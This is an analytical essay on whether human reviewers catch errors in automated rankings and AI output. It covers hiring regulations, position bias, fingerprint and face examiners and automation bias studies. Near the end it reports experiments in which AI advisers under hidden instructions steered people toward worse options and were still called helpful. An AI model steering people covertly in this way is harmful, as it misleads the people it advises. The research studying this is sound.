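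Earlier drafts would have avoided much of this argument because they also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, as a ranking does. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and move closer to other jurisdictions. It also dropped from the risk assessment rules language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

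If the technology is covered, the business must notify people before using it, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and generally let people opt out. According to Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, an employer can avoid the opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and ensures that the tool works properly and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on human involvement to stay outside the rules would be wise to keep training records and logs of which files the recruiter opened, although the definition does not require them.

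California's separate employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, can still cover a ranking that falls outside these rules. The regulations apply even to systems that only facilitate a human decision, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years.

### Colorado and Canada

Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" such as hiring. An output can be a substantial factor if it assists the decision and could alter it. The ranking meets both conditions, even if the recruiter reads all 200 files. Employers would have to assess the system's impact every year and keep the assessments for at least three years after they stop using it. A rejected applicant could appeal, and a person would review the appeal where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start date to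 30 June 2026 while they negotiated changes, so the 2024 text may not be the law now in force.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not private employers, so it would apply to the recruiter only if they worked for the federal government. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, and publishes the result. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must be involved at defined points and a person must make the final decision. If the hiring tool were placed at level III, rejecting 180 applications unread would be hard to defend. At level II it might be allowed, although the department would still have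 to document the decisions and tell applicants how to challenge them.

| Rule | Does reading the top 20 count as review? | Does it take the system outside the rule? | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | For those 20 only | Not for the 180 | How a person was involved in each decision (draft guidance) |
| New York City | The test is the weight of the score | No, because rank alone excluded 180 | Published bias audit; none of the review |
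| California | Probably for those 20 only | Probably not for the 180 | No set log of the review in the definition |
| Colorado (2024 text) | Not relevant to coverage | No | Impact assessments |
| Canada (federal bodies) | Depends on the impact level | No | Published assessment; documented decisions |

### The incentive to add a reviewer on paper

When a rule applies only if human review is absent or weak, an employer can accept the rule's duties, make the review good enough to avoid them, or make the review merely look good enough. The law firm Littler advises employers to weigh the cost of avoiding California's requirements against the cost of complying with them. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, describes how sufficient human involvement avoids "burdensome compliance activities".

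If an employer avoids the rule by having a trained person with real authority consider every applicant, the rule has led to a better review without requiring one. But a cursory review takes far less time. At five minutes each, reading 200 applications takes nearly 17 hours. Reading 20 properly and spending four seconds on each of the other 180 takes under two hours. Both produce a record of 200 human decisions, and the employer gets the same legal benefit from either unless someone examines the time stamps.

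The applicant in 140th place can end up worse off in the second case. If the employer had admitted that software made the decision, a British applicant could have demanded that a person review it, but once a recruiter has clicked "reject", the employer can say that a person already has. The threshold also gives employers no reason to improve a review that already passes, and none of the three tests includes a detection rate. The Colorado and Canadian rules avoid giving employers an incentive to add a minimal review, as does the EU's AI Act, under which a hiring tool stays high-risk whoever reviews its output. However, a careful employer gains little legal advantage over a careless one under these rules.

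### Green's objection to oversight policies

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes an assumption behind all these rules, that people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from various governments. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep discretion over the outcome, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people have this ability, which the evidence suggests they lack. In the studies he reviewed, explanations and warnings about over-reliance had not solved the problem.

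His second argument is that bad oversight can be worse than none. A promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and when the system fails, the blame tends to fall on the front-line reviewer rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that built it. The recruiter, for example, would be responsible for all 200 decisions despite having had time for only 20 of them.

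Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm for a decision and show with evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. For a ranking tool, the agency might have to test its reviewers on lists with known errors and publish how many they corrected. Canada's directive comes closest because its assessment happens before launch, but it does not make approval depend on such a test.

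One good reply is that a reviewer can serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, including slowing a process down, treating people with dignity and giving people someone to hold accountable. They share much of Green's scepticism, and want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's job and equip the reviewer to do it. This argument justifies some review requirements, but it doesn't support a claim that review makes the ranking more accurate. It also does little for the 180 applicants, because the reviewer who is supposed to treat them with dignity gives them no attention.

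In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux instead proposes designing oversight to account for overseers' fallibility and possible bias, for example with collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of the overseers. On this view, Green's institutions and the individual reviewer are not really alternatives. Institutions also fail. The New York audit is a fairly stark example, although it tested enforcement after the fact, not the advance approval that Green wants.

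Green's claim about ability is also probably too broad if it covers every kind of error. For a recruiter, checking a licence in an official register is much easier than sensing that a suitability score of 62 should have been 80. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency or employer could test whether a particular reviewer can catch a particular kind of error, though none of the five rules clearly requires that test.

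## How position and score affect the review of a list

People look at the top of a list much more than at the bottom, so a case's position affects whether a reviewer ever examines it. Search engine researchers have studied this effect closely because they use clicks to judge which results are good, and a result may get clicks merely because it comes first.

### The examination model

In its simplest form, which *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) sets out, the examination model multiplies two chances:

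P(chosen) = P(examined, given its position) × P(judged relevant, if examined)

Suppose people always examine the first result but examine the tenth only one time in five, and 60% of those who examine a certain page judge it relevant and click on it. The page will get clicks from 60% of people when it is ranked first, but from only 12% when it is ranked tenth. Someone who counted clicks would wrongly conclude that the page was five times more relevant in first place. Dividing the 12% by the one-in-five chance of examination recovers the true 60%.

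In this model, position has no effect on judgement, so a person who reaches the tenth result assesses it as they would have at the top of the list. If reviewers behave like this, an employer could remove the effect of position by making them open every file.

*Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a model in which position can affect judgement too. People sometimes click a high-ranked result against their own preference because they trust the ranking, which researchers call trust bias. The formula becomes:

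P(chosen at position k) = α(k) × P(preferred) + β(k)

β(k) is the chance that someone chooses an item at position k that they do not prefer, and α(k) is how much that chance rises if they do prefer it. Suppose α is 0.7 and β is 0.2 in first place. People then choose the first item 90% of the time when they prefer it and 20% of the time when they don't. If β is zero at every position, the formula reduces to the simple model. With trust bias, a reviewer could open all 200 job applications and still favour the ones at the top, so the employer's rule about opening files would solve only part of the problem.

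### Search results in a secretly altered order

Researchers at Cornell University tested for trust bias by changing the order of Google's results without telling the searchers. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, and Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, appear to describe the same experiment. Students used Google to answer ten questions, such as finding a particular statistician's homepage, while a device tracked their eyes. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. The researchers recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. None of the students suspected that anyone had altered the results.

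An earlier phase, with unaltered results, had shown that students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could simply mean that Google had put the better result first. To check, Joachims and colleagues asked other people to judge which result description looked more relevant. Adding together their counts for the normal and swapped groups gives these figures for searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two:

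| | Clicked the first result | Clicked the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students clicked the better result 94% of the time when it came first, but only 38% of the time when it came second. They looked at both results about equally often, so differences in viewing can't easily explain the gap. It looks like the gap comes from trust bias, the tendency to trust higher-ranked results, though a small number of students made all of these clicks.

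Students with the reversed page reacted to the bad order without knowing what was wrong. They looked at more results and clicked further down, at an average position of 4.03 compared with 2.66 in the normal group. Pan and colleagues report that these students were still less successful, so the extra scrutiny did not fully make up for the bad order.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Position again had a larger effect than relevance on where the students looked. They spent 37.6 seconds on the reversed page, compared with 16.5 seconds on the normal one. This time, though, relevance had a much larger effect than position on what they clicked. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the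 page.

About half of the German students found the best result when it was in the worst position, which is better than the Cornell results would suggest. Most of the students were studying library and information management or something similar, and may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each search. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement on using outside judges, but people may rate a result more highly because they have just clicked it, which would make relevance look more important than it was.

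Larger tests also suggest that both position and quality matter. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, swapped the second and third results in a live test of its search engine. Second place still got more clicks than third, but by a smaller margin than usual. The result moved up to second got fewer clicks than the usual second result, and the one moved down to third got more than the usual third.

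*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports three online experiments that measured clicks and trust ratings separately. Each of the 3,196 participants clicked one result on a page of randomly ordered results, then rated how trustworthy a result on the page seemed. People clicked accurate results more often when they ranked higher, but did not rate them as more trustworthy. This fits the simple examination model, since position stopped mattering once the experimenters had directed people to a particular result. However, participants rated trustworthiness, not relevance, so the finding does not rule out the trust bias seen at Cornell.

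### Fingerprint examiners who had to judge every candidate

Web searchers and recruiters can stop partway through a ranked list, but some reviewers have to go through all of it. For example, after a fingerprint search, an examiner decides whether any print on the candidate list matches the mark from the crime scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision.

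The researchers prepared five candidate lists for each of 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality. One list did not contain the true match, and the others had it in first place, near the top, near the bottom or in last place. Half of the marks had lists of 10 candidates and half had lists of 20. The 23 examiners were all qualified to testify in court and believed that these were real cases. Each received one list per mark through the software they used for remote casework. They had to record an identification, an exclusion or "inconclusive" for every candidate, even after finding a match.

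The examiners reviewed 3,680 lists, making 55,200 comparisons. Because they could not skip anyone, the probability that a candidate was examined was close to one at every position, if a quick look counts as examining. Any effect of position would have to come from how carefully the examiners compared the prints or how they interpreted what they saw.

The true match was present in 1,832 comparisons, and examiners failed to identify it in 502 of them, or 27.4%. These misses include both wrong exclusions and wrong "inconclusive" answers. The same table lists 49 false identifications and 1,001 "inconclusive" errors, most of which must concern prints that did not match, since there were only 502 misses. (The three counts add up to 1,552, but the table's own total is 1,516.)

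The share of true matches that examiners missed hardly depended on position:

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second of 10, or third of 20 | 28.3% |
| Eighth of 10, or 15th of 20 | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Examiners missed the match about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With only about 458 matches at each position, the study could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points, but an effect as large as the one in the Cornell table would have been obvious. Position may well have had no clear effect because examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, although the study had no comparison group that was free to stop early.

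### Quick comparisons

The examiners spent longer on the true match when it was in first place than when it was anywhere else. The times for last place are too high because they include the time taken to submit the finished list. Examiners also made more errors in shorter comparisons. Dror and Wertheim fitted a statistical model and found that position mattered more when examiners were quick.

If they used natural logarithms, their coefficients imply that halving the comparison time went with a rise of about 50% in the odds of missing a match below first place, but only about 24% for a match in first place. In quick comparisons, examiners were therefore more likely to miss a match below first place than one in first place, but position made little difference in slow ones.

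The evidence that examiners miss matches by rushing the lower candidates is weaker than it looks. The examiners chose how long to spend on each comparison. A match may take longer to confirm than to dismiss, in which case the wrong decision would cause the short time rather than result from it. Position also affected comparison times, so quick comparisons in first place may have involved different kinds of print from those further down. If rushing did cause many misses, the overall miss rate should have been clearly higher below first place.

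The pattern also did not reappear in a later experiment in the same project, which used new prints and another 1,832 true matches. Position had no significant effect on comparison time, and longer comparisons of lower-placed matches went with more misses, the opposite of the earlier result. Dror and Wertheim call this surprising and add that the estimates must be read alongside the model's interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. The claim that position matters when examiners are quick therefore rests mostly on one experiment.

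### False identifications at the top of the list

False identifications were rare, but they were concentrated near the top. For lists of 10, Dror and Wertheim estimated this relationship:

ln(odds of a false identification) = −4.602 − 0.438 × position

Each step down the list subtracts 0.438 from the logarithm of the odds, which lowers the odds by about 35%. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 155 in first place, 1 in 240 in second place and 1 in 8,000 in tenth place. On lists of 20, the odds fell by about 42% per place.

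Some of the 49 errors were probably accidental clicks. In 37 of them, the examiner had recorded more than one identification on the same list, even though examiners knew that a list could contain at most one match. Double-clicking a button could have caused this. The other 12 false identifications also tended to come from the top of the list, although the trend was no longer significant in lists of 20.

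The 49 errors amount to 0.09% of the 55,200 comparisons. But an examiner who follows the rules can identify only one person per list, so it may be fairer to divide by the 3,680 lists, which gives 1.3%, or 0.3% without the possible slips. Real searches could produce more false identifications, because the study's database held just over 3,000 people's prints, and a database of millions is much more likely to contain a very similar print from the wrong person.

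Similarity could explain why false identifications cluster at the top of the list. The software puts the most similar prints first, and an examiner is more likely to mistake a similar print for a match, so false identifications would come mostly from the top even if examiners ignored the order. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity would cause these errors only on lists without the true match, but examiners also made them on lists where the true match appeared further down.

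This does not follow, because examiners missed more than a quarter of true matches wherever they appeared on the list, and an examiner who has missed the true match can still be fooled by a lookalike near the top. The numbers are also tiny. Excluding the possible slips, there were no false identifications on the lists of 20 that contained the true match and, judging by the regression, only about three on the lists of 10.

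Another of their experiments provides better evidence. The researchers shuffled the prints on some lists, so that a high position no longer meant a close resemblance. False identifications still came mainly from the top, and on lists of 10 they were more likely when the list had been shuffled. The experiment produced only 31 false identifications, so this result is suggestive at best, but it is hard to explain by similarity alone. Examiners may be more willing to accept a print because it comes first.

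### How later summaries describe the study

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) published the first experiment in a journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. In the abstract, they say that the position of the matching print affected wrong exclusions and wrong "inconclusive" answers. They do not mention there that position had no overall effect on these errors, or that their claim depends on comparison time. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think that examiners miss more matches at the bottom of the list.

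In the study by Dror's team, examiners identified the true match about as often when it came first in the search results (73.8%) as when it came last (73.7%). *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners more often declared a match with whichever print came first, whether or not it was the right one, but this is roughly true only for wrong prints. The paper also says the team randomised the order of the results, but the team placed the true match at chosen positions.

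Some fingerprint specialists have proposed shuffling candidate lists and hiding the scores. Judging by this study, that might prevent a few false identifications, but there is little reason to expect it to recover many of the missed matches. Whether it would help therefore depends partly on which error matters more.

### The effect of a score

Candidate lists often show a score beside each name, and the score may influence a reviewer separately from the order. Dror and Wertheim also tested this in two experiments by spreading the scores further apart on some lists. The wider spread had no overall effect on misses in either experiment, though in one of them examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

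Shuffling gave mixed results. In one experiment, giving each print a random place and score raised the odds of a miss by about 47%. It also roughly halved the average score shown beside the true match, so the increase could have come from the lower score, the change of position or both. In the other experiment, shuffling made no significant difference.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to act as facial examiners, to test how confidence scores affect judgments of faces. Participants saw a security-camera image of a robber and three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. The "biometric confidence scores" were always 98, 90 and 84, and the researchers assigned them to the faces at random. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one candidate or "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates'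 photos online and presumed all three men to be innocent.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought the same face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score, but they were no more likely to pick it. Only 110 people picked anyone, so there could still be a modest effect despite the even split. The true share of picks for the face with the top score could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. Even so, the result does not support the claim in the paper's discussion that automation bias impeded the identification of perpetrators.

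The scores alone may not explain the effect on the ratings. The first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so a preference for whichever candidate came first would produce the same pattern. Most participants also did badly on a memory check of the information they had seen, which may have weakened any effect of the scores.

A second task used different faces and replaced the scores with personal details. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having a record of similar crimes, although the study had again assigned the descriptions to faces at random. A plain statement about a person's past may be more persuasive than the difference between scores of 90 and 98. But the men in this task were Black, whereas the men in the score task and most participants were White, so participants may have found these faces harder to tell apart.

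The two research teams' results agree fairly well, even though one team tested trained fingerprint examiners and the other tested untrained members of the public. In both cases, the score seems to have affected either the time people spent or the resemblance they saw, without clearly changing their final decision.

In the score task, 74% of participants identified an innocent man and only 25% correctly chose "none of them", which is more worrying than the effect of the scores. The task had no comparison group without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores contributed. Participants may have assumed that one of the men was the right one just because they were told that software had found three possible matches.

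### How often professional face examiners are wrong

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people who review face recognition results professionally. The Australian Passport Office searches its photos to see whether an applicant already has a passport under another name. The test used real passport photos and the same software. Each list showed eight faces in random order, and half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the applicant was absent.

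| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The passport staff did no better than untrained people, even though such staff check about 60 lists a day. Somebody who answered "absent" every time, without looking at the photos, would have scored 50% but never caught a fraudulent applicant. The staff caught some, so their reviews may still have been useful, but their overall score means that they also wrongly picked out many people.

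The specialists did much better because they picked the wrong face less often, whether or not the applicant's older photo was on the list. When it was, they wrongly answered "absent" about as often as everyone else. Years of service made no difference in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Choosing reviewers by testing them would therefore probably help more than choosing them by seniority.

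Reviewers might perform worse in practice than in this test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. The software also makes the reviewer's task harder because the wrong faces it selects from more than a million photos are those that most resemble the applicant.

Stewart and Kukucka put professional examiners' error rate at around 30%, citing both this study and *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023). But that paper took its figure of 69% for examiners on candidate lists from already published data, apparently the 2015 test. The estimate therefore seems to rest on one measurement of seven people at one agency, working with a limit of 18 seconds.

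Towler and colleagues' new results are much more encouraging. Participants took a professional test in which they rated how strongly each of 20 difficult pairs of photos seemed to show the same person or different people. Accuracy here means the chance that someone rates a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%. Untrained people scored 76.2%, the 16 forensic examiners averaged 91.0%, and 19 forensic laboratories, where several people decided together, averaged 97.4%.

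Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair. They could use their usual tools and could answer "inconclusive", which they did about 9% of the time. None wrongly answered "same person" with high confidence. These conditions are very different from having 18 seconds to review eight faces, and a test with pairs does not involve searching a list. But trained people with enough time and colleagues to consult can be very good at comparing faces.

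Reviewers may also help because they compare faces differently from software. Among pairs that showed different people, those the software rated most alike tended to look less alike to people, and combining human ratings with the software's usually gave better results than using either alone. These results support human review, although only seven pairs in the test showed different people. They also suggest that reviewers should form their own opinions, because a reviewer who defers to the software adds nothing.

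### How long the list should be

A reviewer can't find a true match ranked 15th if the candidate list stops at 10. White and colleagues describe a test with 1.6 million police photos in which leading software put the right person in the top ten for 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the product. With the weakest product, a reviewer who saw only ten faces would not have been shown the right person in a fifth of searches.

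A longer list includes more of these matches but also more wrong faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2018 experiment by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson as evidence that longer lists make people less accurate at identifying faces. The fingerprint examiners, however, missed matches about equally often on lists of 10 and 20 in all three experiments, although in the first they spent less time on each true match when the list was longer.

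Suppose a list of 10 contains the right person 90% of the time, and the reviewer finds that person in 60% of those cases. The search then succeeds 54% of the time. If a list of 20 contains the right person 93% of the time but the reviewer finds them in only 57% of those cases, the search succeeds 53% of the time, so the extra work makes the result slightly worse. If the reviewer's accuracy had stayed at 60%, the longer list would have raised the success rate to 56%. To choose the right length, an agency has to measure both the software's accuracy and how its own reviewers perform on lists of different lengths.

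### An arrest after a face search

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had run an image from the shop's security video through face recognition software, and the search led to Williams's driving licence photo. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

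The contractor confirmed the software's result before the arrest, but this check was much less independent than it seemed. The contractor was comparing the same poor video with a face that the software had selected because it resembled the man in that video. A resemblance strong enough to produce a false match has a fair chance of fooling a person too.

The same thing can happen to experts. Dror and Wertheim discuss the FBI's investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, in which the bureau mistakenly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The two prints were remarkably similar, and the FBI could find such a close match because it had searched tens of millions of prints. An examiner who compares a mark with the prints of one known suspect will rarely see two different people's prints look so alike. A close resemblance is therefore weaker evidence after a search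 that large, but Dror and Wertheim found no professional guideline that examiners should raise their standard for declaring a match in such cases.

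## Whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation

The fingerprint examiners described above compared every candidate on the list and still missed more than a quarter of the true matches. A reviewer therefore has to open the right file and then notice that the output is wrong.

In studies of simulated flight published from 1999 onwards, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues distinguished the two forms of automation bias described earlier, calling them omission errors and commission errors. A recruiter makes an omission error by overlooking a forged certificate that the software did not flag, and a commission error by rejecting a good applicant because the software recommended rejection.

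Most recent experiments study commission errors by showing people a wrong output and recording what they do with it. In the data, someone who notices an error and lets it stand looks the same as someone who never noticed it.

### How much wrong output gets through

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers had the information to spot a wrong mark. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

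The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how many points, on average, their marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw difference is smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

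Teachers left roughly half of the harsh error and about 60% of the lenient one uncorrected, whoever had supposedly made it. They almost certainly saw which answers were correct. Some may have been unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10, and several wrote in their comments that a mark should allow for illness, learning difficulties or a hard family life. A teacher who gives a 4 for such reasons has noticed the error and chosen to correct only part of it.

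Errors are harder to catch when nobody marks the answers first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them choose the errors. Each worker saw ten tables. The results cover the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. The rules for a correct figure appeared at the bottom of every screen.

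| Suggestion | Workers who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong: real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Wrong: figure that breaks the rules of definition | 31% |
| Right, but only someone who knows the rules can tell | 21% |

These workers found it fairly easy to compare two numbers but harder to apply an accounting rule. The last row covers one table, from the company BlackBerry, where nearly four in five workers rejected a correct figure. The same gap in accounting knowledge seems to have made workers miss errors in some tables and reject a correct figure in this one, so telling them to be more suspicious would not have helped much. Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, which is better than accepting everything (43%) or rejecting everything (57%).

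The best-described figures for professionals doing their own job come from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 specialists, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a prediction from working AI software. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test.

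Pathologists changed 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI from right to wrong after wrong advice, which is the study's 7% "automation bias rate". The 560 include all the cases where the software was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that the pathologists followed. If, for example, the software was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, the pathologists would have received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of those.

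Another 29 assessments went from wrong to right after correct advice. By this count the advice did slightly more harm than good, yet the specialists' estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The two measures can differ because the count includes only estimates that crossed the 25% line, even by a fairly small move, and leaves out those that became more accurate without crossing it.

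The study had no group that estimated the images twice without AI. Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task, so some of the 38 might have changed their answer anyway, and some of the improvement might have come from practice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found similar rates, between 6% and 11%, which makes it less likely that their figure is a fluke.

### Following advice when neither option is wrong

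A trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, produced a much higher figure. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative and asked them to estimate whether an advisory programme for farms worked, then recommend expanding or ending it. An AI agent wrote code and discussed the analysis with them.

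Each analyst had to make four choices of method. One was whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its recommendation if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

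This figure measures deference to the agent. It can't show how often people miss errors, because the researchers picked choices where experts could defend either option, so there were no wrong outputs to detect. An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent argued for it had not made a mistake, nor had one who resisted. Deferring can even be sensible when someone has no strong view and hears a good argument for one of two sound methods, since accepting it does little harm.

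The result also does not imply that the analysts would have followed 86% of bad suggestions, because a bad suggestion gives an expert something to object to. The trial's closest evidence on this comes from analysts who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Those who switched gave up a view they held, but the one they adopted was equally reasonable.

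The agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and the agent's preference on the final recommendation itself had no clear effect (17 percentage points, p = 0.07). The analysis suggests that advice on small technical choices can determine a conclusion that the expert then reaches independently.

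When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. An employer who asks recruiters to write down a reason for each decision would also have trouble telling the two apart, since a recruiter who has absorbed the software's reasoning will write a good reason.

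The agent also helped prevent serious flaws in method or code, which appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A reviewer who always resisted the agent would presumably have lost some of that benefit.

An experiment published a month earlier did include wrong options. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. They had designed one option to be the best, but some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring the worse option five- to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for financial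 decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Of the people these advisers misled, 76% to 87% still called them helpful.

Many people wrongly followed the advice, but these advisers were trying to mislead them. When a CV sorter misreads a foreign degree, its output comes with no arguments for the mistake, so these figures probably overstate how often a reviewer would accept an ordinary error.

### Why people accept wrong output

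Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias: people search less for other evidence, they keep their judgement close to the number on the screen, they believe the system is competent, or they get no reward for the effort of disagreeing. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the number might reduce its influence on people's judgement, for example, but would not make disagreeing easier or reward it.

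**Less searching** is a natural explanation for omission errors, since a person who relies on an alarm has less reason to look around. It cannot fully explain commission errors, because the Greek teachers had the correct and incorrect answers listed in front of them and the AI label still affected their marks. For the online workers, time spent is only a rough guide to how hard they searched. They took about as long over wrong suggestions as over right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long over suggestions they misjudged as over those they judged correctly. In a statistical model, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. None of these experiments tracked what people looked at, so searching remains the least tested of the causes.

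**Anchoring.** People who see a number tend to give an answer close to it, even if they know it may be wrong. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the software estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight given to the software's estimate is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, even this partial trust has moved the pathologist from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side.

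Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the specialists' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's had 0.44. This is not obviously a bias, because according to research they cite, a rational person would give independent, well-meant advice roughly half the weight. People usually give it only about 30%. But the specialists could not fully disregard the software's estimate when it was inaccurate, though it influenced them less.

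A ten-second countdown raised the weight reviewers gave the software from 0.41 to 0.48. Reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. The errors in those 19 cases were larger with the countdown, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anchoring cannot explain the effect of the AI label on the teachers, because both groups saw the same proposed mark of 5. It may explain much of the error that remained under both labels, but the experiment cannot show whether it does, because no group marked the exercise without a proposed mark. Some teachers might have given marks well below 8 even without seeing the 5.

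The label directly tests the effect of believing that the system is competent, or at least the effect of what people assume about AI. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers how able, responsible and fair the grader was, among other traits. They calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares overlap because the researchers calculated each one separately. On this account, teachers let a harsh mark stand because strictness made the AI look competent.

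The effect of the label is fairly secure, but there are two problems with the explanation that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able. The teachers answered these questions after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done, and Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

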